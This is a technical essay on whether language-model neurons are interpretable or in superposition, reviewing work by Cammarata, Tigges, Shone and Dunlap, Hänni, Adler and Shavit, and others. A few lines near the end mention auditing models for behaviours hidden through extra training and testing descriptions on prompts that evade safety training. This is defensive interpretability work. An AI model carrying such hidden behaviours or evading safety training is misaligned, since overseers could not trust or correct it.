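When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements others had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. Better tools can't account for all of the difference, because the original architecture still produces messy late layers when Cammarata retrains it.

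This result is hard to explain by superposition. If a network mixes features because it has too few neurons, another network with the same number of neurons, trained on the same photographs, should mix them too. Cammarata concludes that the late layers of the original network had learned badly. The same might be true of AlexNet, in which Dey and colleagues found neurons a poor basis for explanation. AlexNet dates from 2012 and lacks most of these improvements.

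Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific kinds. In a more extreme experiment that 雷峰网 describes, Cammarata shrank an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so information could not bypass the 10 neurons. They stayed interpretable but became broader. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

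Cammarata takes this as evidence against superposition, since a layer so short of room should have started to mix unrelated features. However, the theory doesn't clearly predict mixing here. In the 2022 toy model, unrelated features shared dimensions only when they were sparse, and McGrath's "confused feature" was something like the sum of two dense ones. Curves are common in photographs, so a neuron that adds up curves at all angles is roughly what we would expect from the toy model. Shrinking a layer whose features are rare, such as the names of particular people in a language model, would be a better test.

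### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron spreads during training to detect something nearby, then something further away. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also followed the least legible neurons in the original InceptionV1 architecture through training, and found that they were coming to detect nearby features that made sense.

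These histories explain how a neuron came to respond to different things, but they don't remove the ambiguity. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then comes to respond also to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. A researcher who sees this neuron fire still doesn't know whether the picture contains a dog or broccoli.

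People can also find a chain of plausible steps between almost any two things. Researchers could check for this by mixing real histories with invented ones that link randomly chosen inputs, then seeing whether raters can tell them apart. A stronger check would be to use what a neuron detects early in training to predict what it will respond to later.

Even if the links are real, related features can be in superposition too. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, words that tend to occur together had overlapping directions, and the layer still represented far more words than it had dimensions. So related triggers for a neuron are evidence against arbitrary packing, but they don't show that the layer has a neuron for every feature.

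### The two poles of a neuron

For language models, Cammarata counts the jobs of poles rather than of whole neurons. A ReLU neuron's output can't be negative, but many recent models, including Qwen and Llama, use neurons that multiply two readings of the incoming vector $h$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are vectors of learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If the first reading, $g \cdot h$, is strongly negative, SiLU returns almost zero and the neuron's output is also close to zero. If it is strongly positive, the gate is open, and the output has the same sign as the second reading, $u \cdot h$. With $g \cdot h = 4$, for example, the output is 11.8 when $u \cdot h = 3$ and $-11.8$ when $u \cdot h = -3$. A pole is one of these two signs. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where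 $w$ is a fixed vector, so its positive pole adds a positive multiple of $w$ and its negative pole adds a negative multiple. The two poles may respond to different inputs.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. By comparison, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% is still 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

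Counting poles makes neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. In an antipodal pair, the simplest case of superposition, two unrelated features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If a neuron stored such a pair, each of its poles would represent one feature, so both would count as clean. To rule this out, an audit would also have to check whether each neuron's two poles are related, as V shapes and round shapes arguably are.

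### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on judgments about whether two triggers belong together. For example, closely related idioms in two languages could count as one thing or two. Cammarata cares more about why things share a neuron, and included a number only because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

Automated tools can overcount a neuron's jobs. One tool, which looked only at the preceding text, reported that a neuron for the Titanic had several unrelated jobs, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata says that closer inspection almost always resolves an apparent mixture in a similar way. Correcting such errors is reasonable, but if researchers look harder for a connection only in neurons that seem mixed, the share they classify as clean can only go up.

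People can also miss a real connection because they lack the concept. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is looking at a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction has one meaning, but the researcher can't recognise it. Raters can therefore make mistakes both ways, so Cammarata's 90% and the old 1.7% both depend on the raters as well as the network.

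inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the essay, announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Strong and weak activations

The count also depends on how weak an activation researchers are willing to include. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and the Titanic neuron does so for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says that weak activations mostly add related things. Looking only at strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though this is based on relatively small samples.

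Bricken and colleagues made the opposite choice in 2023. Jermyn rated neurons on examples from their whole range of activity, and the median neuron scored 0. The choice of examples could explain much of the gap between that score and Cammarata's figures, but Bricken's model was also far smaller, which could also have contributed.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives a reason to expect this. It reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept also respond to other concepts, and that different concepts tend to activate a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. If one concept typically produces strong activations and another produces moderate ones, a neuron will seem to respond to only one concept when a researcher studies only its strong activations.

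Ignoring weak activations is easier to justify if they hardly affect the model's behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%, although inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token to keep the increase that small. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

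So the strong activations are a sensible place to start, but the rest may still matter. A rare but serious behaviour might depend on moderate activations that hardly change the loss on ordinary text.

### Grouping firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues try to rely less on anyone's idea of a single concept by looking at what a neuron does inside the network. When the neuron fires, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. These connections form a small circuit around the neuron. They then cluster the circuits from many firings, and each cluster is a mode of the neuron. Two texts that seem unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them through the same connections.

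Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. The others had a few modes, which the researchers could usually describe. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a short description can cover a neuron's important firings, even if it has to list more than one function.

One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. These could be counted as one job because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", or because Colorado has tornadoes. Researchers can check such an explanation by tracing the neuron's connections. If the spelling explains both responses, both should rely on input from neurons that detect those letters. Researchers still have to judge how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode.

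Using a mixture-of-experts model may also affect how clean the neurons look. In two other such models, inneratom-ai found that the experts' neurons were unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens instead of the router. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens before they reach the neurons. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

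### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts the neuron's behavior. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a neuron's description and a passage of text, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text.

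Using random text as the comparison makes the test easy. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so a vague description like "places in the American West" would work almost as well as "Colorado" for picking out the passages that activate a Colorado neuron. To tell the two descriptions apart, the test would need passages about Utah and Wyoming.

An accuracy of 95% would also mean less for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also about 5,000 of the others. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picked out would actually activate the neuron.

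The simulation test is more demanding because it requires estimating how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The researchers ablated a neuron, which raised the model's loss, and then put back activations that a judge model had estimated from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this reversed 73% of the increase that the method could at best reverse. The share of the total increase may be smaller. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the method could reverse at most 0.008 of that, 73% would mean a recovery of 0.0058, or 58% of the total.

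Agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. This is hard with a vague or mistaken description, so it is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the strongest activations. It is weaker evidence that they capture a rare second mode, because the text only has to trigger one mode.

Comparisons with networks that have random weights, and so have learned nothing, would help too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods, including SAEs and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against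 explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline in their work on modes. For the descriptions, one such test would be to give the judge a similar neuron's description instead and measure how far its accuracy falls.

The choice of texts also matters because people want interpretability partly to anticipate how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, or on a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. testingthewaters suggests testing descriptions on such texts and asking whether they predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

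### What a neuron writes

All of these descriptions start with when a neuron fires. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also ask what the neuron contributes when it fires. A neuron always adds a positive or negative multiple of the same vector $w$ to the residual stream. Researchers can read $w$ from the weights, whereas a list of the neuron's triggers depends on which texts they search.

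In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the Gospel writer John. These triggers look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap interpret such vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how small changes in one set of numbers change another. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to get a single linear map for each layer. This map translates a vector in the middle of the model into tokens the model may go on to produce. Using the J-lens, they estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

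The estimate partly reflects a change of definition, because it counts a neuron's jobs by its output rather than its triggers. By that count, the "John" neuron has one job instead of two. The output is more useful for understanding how the neuron affects the next word, but someone using the neuron to detect conversations about password cracking would get false alarms from Bible study. The words "at once" also matter, because a neuron that adds one concept with its positive pole and an unrelated one with its negative pole never adds both together.

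Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the J-lens's average. They built an improved version that mostly discards these gradients and filters out spurious tokens. A noisy lens could hide a neuron's second concept or suggest one that isn't there, so the 1% figure might change with a better lens.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing in different layers. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from one layer to the next, which would make neurons hard to compare across a model. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This makes neurons more practical units, because a researcher doesn't need a new dictionary for every layer.

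But legible neurons don't rule out superposition in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accordingly expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

### From legible neurons to an understood model

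A model's knowledge of a single fact can depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier evidence that facts are spread across neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This looks more like what Olah called composition, in which several meaningful units combine, than like an arbitrary code. A researcher who can read every neuron must therefore still work out how the neurons combine. Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

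Several researchers doubt that the new results change the outlook much, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far.

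Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look. A full account of the model would need each neuron's exact response, its weaker activations and its interactions with millions of other neurons, all of which a short description of the neuron's main function leaves out.

Neurons may be useful well before anyone has such an account. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their triggers and outputs and used them on practical tasks without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their outputs, used as steering vectors, changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models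 through additional training.

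## Do networks compute with superposed features or only store them?

A network can have superposition in its residual stream without having it in its neurons. Each neuron has its own axis in its layer, so a network could use each one to detect a single feature, even if the neuron reads that feature from a residual stream in superposition and writes the result back to it.

If so, researchers who study neurons and researchers who study feature directions could both be right, but about different parts of the network. Neurons would be good units for explaining what a layer computes, while explaining what the stream holds would still require a dictionary of overlapping directions. But if a layer uses the same neurons to compute many unrelated features, each neuron does a small part of many computations, and describing neurons one at a time would miss what the layer does.

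Results about storage don't show whether networks can compute with superposed features, because they concern recovering a feature's value after compression. An MLP also has to compute new features from existing ones, such as "a French text about cricket" from "French" and "about cricket". When one neuron takes part in two such computations, their results can interfere with each other.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that computed with superposed features. According to Shi and colleagues, it had to output the absolute values of sparse features that could be positive or negative, using fewer neurons than features. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, a separate circuit for each feature would need two neurons per feature. The trained network shared neurons between features. In one circuit, a feature wrongly raised another feature's output, and another neuron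 pushed that output below zero so that the final ReLU removed the error.

### One AND through shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how far this sharing can go. A layer receives $n$ on-off inputs, at most $k$ of them on at once, and has to compute the logical AND of every pair. For each pair, a weighted sum of the layer's neurons should be close to 1 if both inputs are on and close to 0 otherwise. One neuron per pair would be enough, since $\text{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$ is exactly the AND of $x_i$ and $x_j$, but 1,000 inputs would then require 499,500 neurons.

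Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset $S$ of the inputs:

$$a = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{i \in S} x_i - 1\right)$$

Each neuron stays at zero unless at least two inputs in its subset are on. We read the AND of a pair by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's subset includes each input with probability 1/10. About 100 neurons then have both "French" and "cricket" in their subsets. If these two inputs and two others are on, each of the 100 neurons receives 2 from the pair, loses 1 to the bias, and receives 0.1 on average from each of the other two inputs, so the average reading is 1.2. If "French" and three inputs other than "cricket" are on, "French" cancels the bias and the other three bring the average reading to 0.3. Averaging over 100 neurons keeps random variation to about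 0.05, so a threshold of 0.75 almost always correctly detects whether "French" and "cricket" are both on.

| Members of the pair that are on | Average reading with 4 inputs on | Average reading with 20 inputs on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| One | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 1.1 |

The layer computes all 499,500 ANDs using one neuron for every 50 ANDs, but this depends on the inputs being sparse. When 20 inputs are on, the readout for a pair with only one active member is 1.9, higher than the 1.2 for a fully active pair when four inputs are on, so no single threshold works for both cases.

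Each neuron has about 100 inputs in its subset, so it helps to compute about 4,950 ANDs. It therefore responds to thousands of unrelated pairs of inputs, and no short description would cover them.

For a fixed $k$, the saving grows as $n$ becomes very large. Hänni and colleagues give a width of about $n^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are in superposition. Shi and colleagues report $\sqrt{n}$ for the same case, and order $\log^8 n$ if each input has its own axis. These rates are a poor guide to layers of realistic size. For a million inputs, $\log_2^8 n$ is about 25 billion, while the number of pairs is about 500 billion.

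The construction also complicates the search for such computations in trained models. Its connections are random, so they don't favor any particular pair. Hänni and colleagues show that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ neurons. A probe for "French and about cricket" could therefore succeed on a layer that has learned nothing about either. To show that a model computes this feature for a purpose, a researcher would have to show that later layers use it.

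### Why computing needs more width than storing

When few features are active at once, the width needed to store $N$ features grows only with $\log N$. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that the width needed to compute new features can't, in general, grow that slowly.

Their argument counts the bits in the weights. Suppose a network must produce $N$ outputs, each the AND of a particular pair of inputs. Somebody hands us a list of pairs in an arbitrary order, and output 1 has to be the AND of the first pair, output 2 that of the second, and so on. The same pairs can appear in $N!$ orders, and each order needs different weights. An architecture that can handle every order must therefore have at least $N!$ possible settings of its weights, which takes

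$$\log_2 N! \approx N \log_2 N$$

bits. For a million outputs, the exact figure is about 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds two bits, the network needs at least 9.2 million weights, and a square matrix with that many weights is about 3,000 neurons wide. By comparison, $\log_2$ of a million is only 20.

Adler and Shavit show that, in general, a network needs at least on the order of $N\log N$ parameters and $\sqrt{N \log N}$ neurons to compute $N$ features. Shi and colleagues add that the bound on neurons assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. Under these assumptions, $m$ neurons can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features. The bounds also cover permutations, in which each input has to trigger one arbitrary output.

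The argument for the limit still works if the network fails on a fixed share of the listed pairs, as long as that share is below half. Adler and Shavit measure failures only on inputs that turn on exactly one listed pair. If the list contains few of the possible pairs, a network that always outputs zero would be right on most other inputs.

They also construct a network that comes close to the limit. According to Shi and colleagues, it uses about $\sqrt{N}\log N$ neurons. It works exactly if at most two inputs are active. Handling $k$ active inputs multiplies the number of neurons needed by about $k2^k \log n$, and $k2^k$ alone is 10,240 for $k = 10$.

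The lower bounds apply to a whole family of tasks, and a particular task in it can need a much smaller network. Computing all pairwise ANDs of $n$ inputs gives about $n^2/2$ outputs, yet Hänni and colleagues do it with fewer neurons than the bound seems to require. Their task is always the same, so the weights don't have to specify an arbitrary list. Much of the information in a language model is more like such a list, for example which city is the capital of which country, so the bounds are probably relevant to how it stores facts.

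Even so, they allow a lot of superposition. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has $m = 14{,}336$ neurons, so $m^2/\log_2 m$ is about 15 million, or roughly a thousand features per neuron, up to a constant factor. Whether a trained network could use this capacity depends on how much noise it can tolerate.

### Errors over many layers

A small error in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input. In the earlier example with 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the noise in each reading had a standard deviation of 0.11. If 20 layers each added independent noise of this size and nothing removed it, the standard deviation would grow to $0.11 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.49$. The reading for an absent feature would then exceed a detection threshold of 0.5 about one time in six.

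A network can clean up an on-off feature by rounding it:

$$r(z) = \text{ReLU}\left(2z - \tfrac12\right) - \text{ReLU}\left(2z - \tfrac32\right)$$

This correction turns any reading below 0.25 into 0 and any reading above 0.75 into 1. It takes two neurons per feature, so correcting the readings of 100,000 features separately would take 200,000 neurons. A layer with that many neurons could have given each feature its own. The correction is therefore only worthwhile if features also share the neurons that perform it.

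Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct. The correction gives each feature a random code with entries of −1, 0 and 1, then rounds. They sketch a proof that such a network can imitate a circuit of width $n$ with at most $k$ active features on nearly all inputs. It needs twice the circuit's depth and a width of about

$$n^{2/3}k^2$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. If $k$ is small, the saving is real. If $k = 50$, however, $k^2$ is 2,500, and the shared network is narrower than the original circuit only when $n$ exceeds about 16 billion. Better constructions may exist, but this one would be a poor bargain for a language model with dozens of active features.

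Adler and Shavit prevent errors from building up with depth in a different way. Their network recovers the exact on-off values and re-encodes them before passing them on. Inputs that affect only a few outputs get separate channels with overlapping directions, and inputs that affect many outputs use a shared code. The network still needs far more resources when many inputs are active.

Rounding also loses information when a feature's strength matters. A reading of 0.8 might mean that the model is fairly confident or that a text is mildly sarcastic, and rounding would turn it into 1 in either case. The published corrections therefore don't show how a network would protect features that vary continuously.

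A network that corrects errors should mostly ignore small random changes to its activations. Gupta and colleagues found something like this for weekdays, where small changes near one day had little effect on later layers. But a few neurons that each recognise one weekday would produce the same result without superposition among neurons.

### The toy network that seemed to compute more

Constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In 2025, Dan Braun and others appeared to have a trained example. Their network had 50 hidden ReLU neurons and had to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse features. With one neuron per feature, it could compute 50 of these functions perfectly but would have to ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than that solution would give, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

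Bhagat and colleagues, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the network's residual connection. This connection carried the 100 features past the neurons along fixed random directions. The directions overlapped, so a little of each feature leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was equivalent to training a plain MLP to produce

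$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where $M$ is a matrix that comes from these overlaps. The researchers who designed the task had intended only the $\text{ReLU}(x)$ part. The network could lower its loss by fitting some of $Mx$, which is a linear mixture, without computing any additional ReLU functions.

The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, even when they started from a network trained with the mixing and continued training without it. The directions the trained neurons used also lay mostly among the 50 directions along which $M$ has the strongest effect. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single training runs, and that a model built by hand from $M$ reproduced the pattern of the loss but not its full size. The exact mechanism is still unclear, but the original result is no longer good evidence of computation in superposition.

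Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 sequel that did find computation in superposition. In it, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and changed the loss. The network computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the others when trained with the usual squared error, but it computed all 100 with nearly equal errors when the loss used higher powers of the error.

The choice of power matters because it determines how heavily large errors count. Suppose there are 100 features. Ignoring half of them gives 50 features an error of 1 and the rest no error, while sharing neurons gives all 100 an error of 0.8. The squared errors add up to 50 for ignoring half and 64 for sharing, so ignoring half is better. The fourth powers add up to 50 and about 41, so sharing is better.

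With the fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this code by moving one feature's activation pattern to the neurons of another. The network's strongest output changed to the other feature in every pair they tested. Replacing the trained weights with an approximation that had only three adjustable numbers raised the loss by at most 13%. The network's outputs were too small, however, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

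So gradient training can find shared codes for computation, at least under some losses. Language models are usually trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. This loss also penalises large errors heavily, since it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. But it is measured on a prediction that combines many features, and the toy experiments don't show whether it would favour shared codes.

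### Linsefors's argument

When Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, the claim concerns well-trained networks that are at or near full capacity, because a network with room to spare has no reason to compress anything. Linsefors gave four reasons in November 2026:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
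- Correcting the errors is probably not worth the cost.
- Researchers who decomposed a language model's weights found fewer live MLP parts than MLP neurons.

The constructions support the arguments about noise and correction. A neuron that reads from the stream picks up interference from overlapping directions. If it also serves several computations, it adds more interference and writes the result back into the crowded stream. Correcting this with the method of Hänni and colleagues would use half the layers, which could otherwise do other useful computation. However, these are drawbacks of known methods, and training might find more efficient ones. A language model may also work well despite a few wrong readings if most of them barely affect the next token.

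It is less clear whether networks need superposition more in the residual stream than in their MLP neurons. The stream has to carry information from all earlier layers in a few thousand dimensions, and a single MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. But Adler and Shavit's lower bounds show that computing features takes much more width than storing them. A network might therefore run short of neurons before it runs short of stream dimensions, even though it has more neurons. It would then benefit from sharing neurons among features, if it could keep the noise low enough.

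The count of live parts is the only one of the four reasons that comes from measuring a trained language model.

### Splitting the weights into parts

The count comes from parameter decomposition, a method for finding a network's mechanisms in its weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), which Linsefors also co-authored, introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

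VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents miss, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so VPD can in principle find more mechanisms than a layer has neurons.

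A separate network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and runs the model with the altered weights. A subcomponent with importance 1 is unchanged, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere from zero to full strength. The training objective is to keep the model's output the same with as few important subcomponents as possible. During training, some multipliers are drawn at random and others are found by searching for the combination that changes the output most. An additional penalty favours subcomponents that matter on few inputs, because otherwise one subcomponent could combine several independent mechanisms.

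Letting unimportant subcomponents take any strength is a strict requirement. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so VPD could discard them if the test removed all supposedly unimportant subcomponents together. But removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 were important at a typical token. The model's MLPs have 12,288 neurons in total.

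| Layer | MLP neurons | Live subcomponents, including attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 | 3,709 |
| 1 | 3,072 | 848 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 1,943 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 3,472 |

In layer 1, attention accounts for 386 of the 848 live subcomponents, which leaves about 460 for the two MLP matrices. If every neuron had its own mechanism, with one subcomponent for its input and another for its output, we would expect 6,144 in those matrices. Braun and colleagues found about the same number of live subcomponents when they doubled or quadrupled the number allowed, so the low total isn't simply a result of allowing too few.

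### Whether the count can settle the matter

A layer can compute in superposition even if one of its matrices has fewer subcomponents than the layer has neurons. In the example with 10,000 neurons and 499,500 ANDs, the input matrix, which feeds the neurons, needs only 1,000 subcomponents, one for each input. If later layers used all the ANDs, the output matrix, which carries the results back to the residual stream, would need a separate subcomponent for each AND. So only a low count in the output matrix is evidence against large-scale computation in superposition.

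The threshold for counting a subcomponent as live could also exclude rare mechanisms. A subcomponent that is fully important at one token in two million has an average importance of 0.0000005, so it would count as dead. Rare features can share neurons with the least interference, because they seldom occur together.

The model's performance suggests that VPD misses something. With all subcomponents switched on, the loss was 2.72, close to the original 2.71. When Braun and colleagues kept only those with an importance above zero at each token, the loss rose to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training, and what it learned afterwards may involve mechanisms that the importance estimates leave out.

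The search for damaging combinations also found weaknesses. The average divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320. Braun and colleagues point out that complete robustness might not be desirable, since a thorough enough search could build new behaviour out of parts the model doesn't use on that input. But the result makes it harder to treat the live subcomponents as a complete list of the parts the model uses on an input.

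Even an accurate low count wouldn't show that each neuron serves only one mechanism. A subcomponent in the input matrix can write to many neurons. With 460 MLP subcomponents and 3,072 neurons, layer 1 may spread each mechanism over several neurons, and researchers would still need to study those neurons together. The layer may also have more neurons than it needs, in which case it wouldn't test Linsefors's claim, which is about networks near full capacity.

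The count does make it less likely that every MLP carries out far more common computations than it has neurons. One check would be to run VPD on the 50-neuron network trained with the fourth-power loss. If VPD found about 100 mechanisms, a low count in a language model would be stronger evidence that the model has few mechanisms. Braun and colleagues report that parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms in toy models with superposed representations. This is encouraging, but computing with features in superposition is harder than representing them that way.

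### More facts than neurons

Language models seem to know far more facts than they have neurons, which looks like a strong argument for superposition in the MLPs. But a fact doesn't need its own neuron. Suppose a layer has 30 neurons, and each subject activates three of them. Each neuron votes for all the answers it belongs to. The correct answer gets three votes and every other answer gets at most two, so the layer can distinguish

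$$\binom{30}{3} = 4{,}060$$

subjects and give each its own answer. The neurons could all have clear meanings. If "France" activates neurons for Europe, for countries and for the French language, and "capital" activates another, their combined votes might favour "Paris" without any neuron for that fact.

With this method, the layer can look up only one fact at a time. If two subjects activated six different neurons between them, 20 answers would get three votes each. This is less of a problem in a transformer, where the MLP works on each position separately. But one position may still need several facts at once.

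The number of facts an MLP can store depends on its number of weights, and a layer has many weights for each neuron. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this by calculating the weights of a fact-storing MLP without gradient training. They treat a fact as a pair of vectors, a key such as "France" and a value such as "Paris". The MLP stores a fact if, given the key, its output has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value.

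Their MLP reads the key through two random matrices and combines the results into a pattern of neuron activations, $\phi(k_i)$. A final matrix $B$ turns this pattern into the value. A Hebbian memory, named after the idea that connections grow stronger between units that are active together, stores pairs by adding up their products. In its simplest form,

$$B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$$

where $v_i$ is the value that belongs to key $k_i$. If we now look up $k_j$, the output is

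$$B\,\phi(k_j) = \|\phi(k_j)\|^2\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)\right) v_i$$

The sum over other facts is interference. It stays small if different keys produce nearly perpendicular patterns, and the lookup succeeds as long as the correct value still scores highest.

Garcia and colleagues prove that their construction stores $F$ facts with about $F \log F$ parameters, the best possible rate. Adler and Shavit's bound for permutations has the same form, because assigning an arbitrary value to each key is a kind of permutation. A gated MLP with 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons has about 7.1 million weights, which is enough for about 380,000 facts, or more than 100 per neuron, ignoring constant factors. Garcia and colleagues also cite experiments in which trained language models store facts at close to the optimal rate.

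These results show that a network can store more facts than it has neurons, but not that each neuron has a clear meaning. In the calculated MLP, each neuron applies random weights to the key, so it responds to an arbitrary set of keys and is as mixed as the neurons in the network of shared ANDs. The example with 30 neurons reaches a similar capacity per neuron with neurons that do have clear meanings, but only if the subjects have properties that indicate the right answers.

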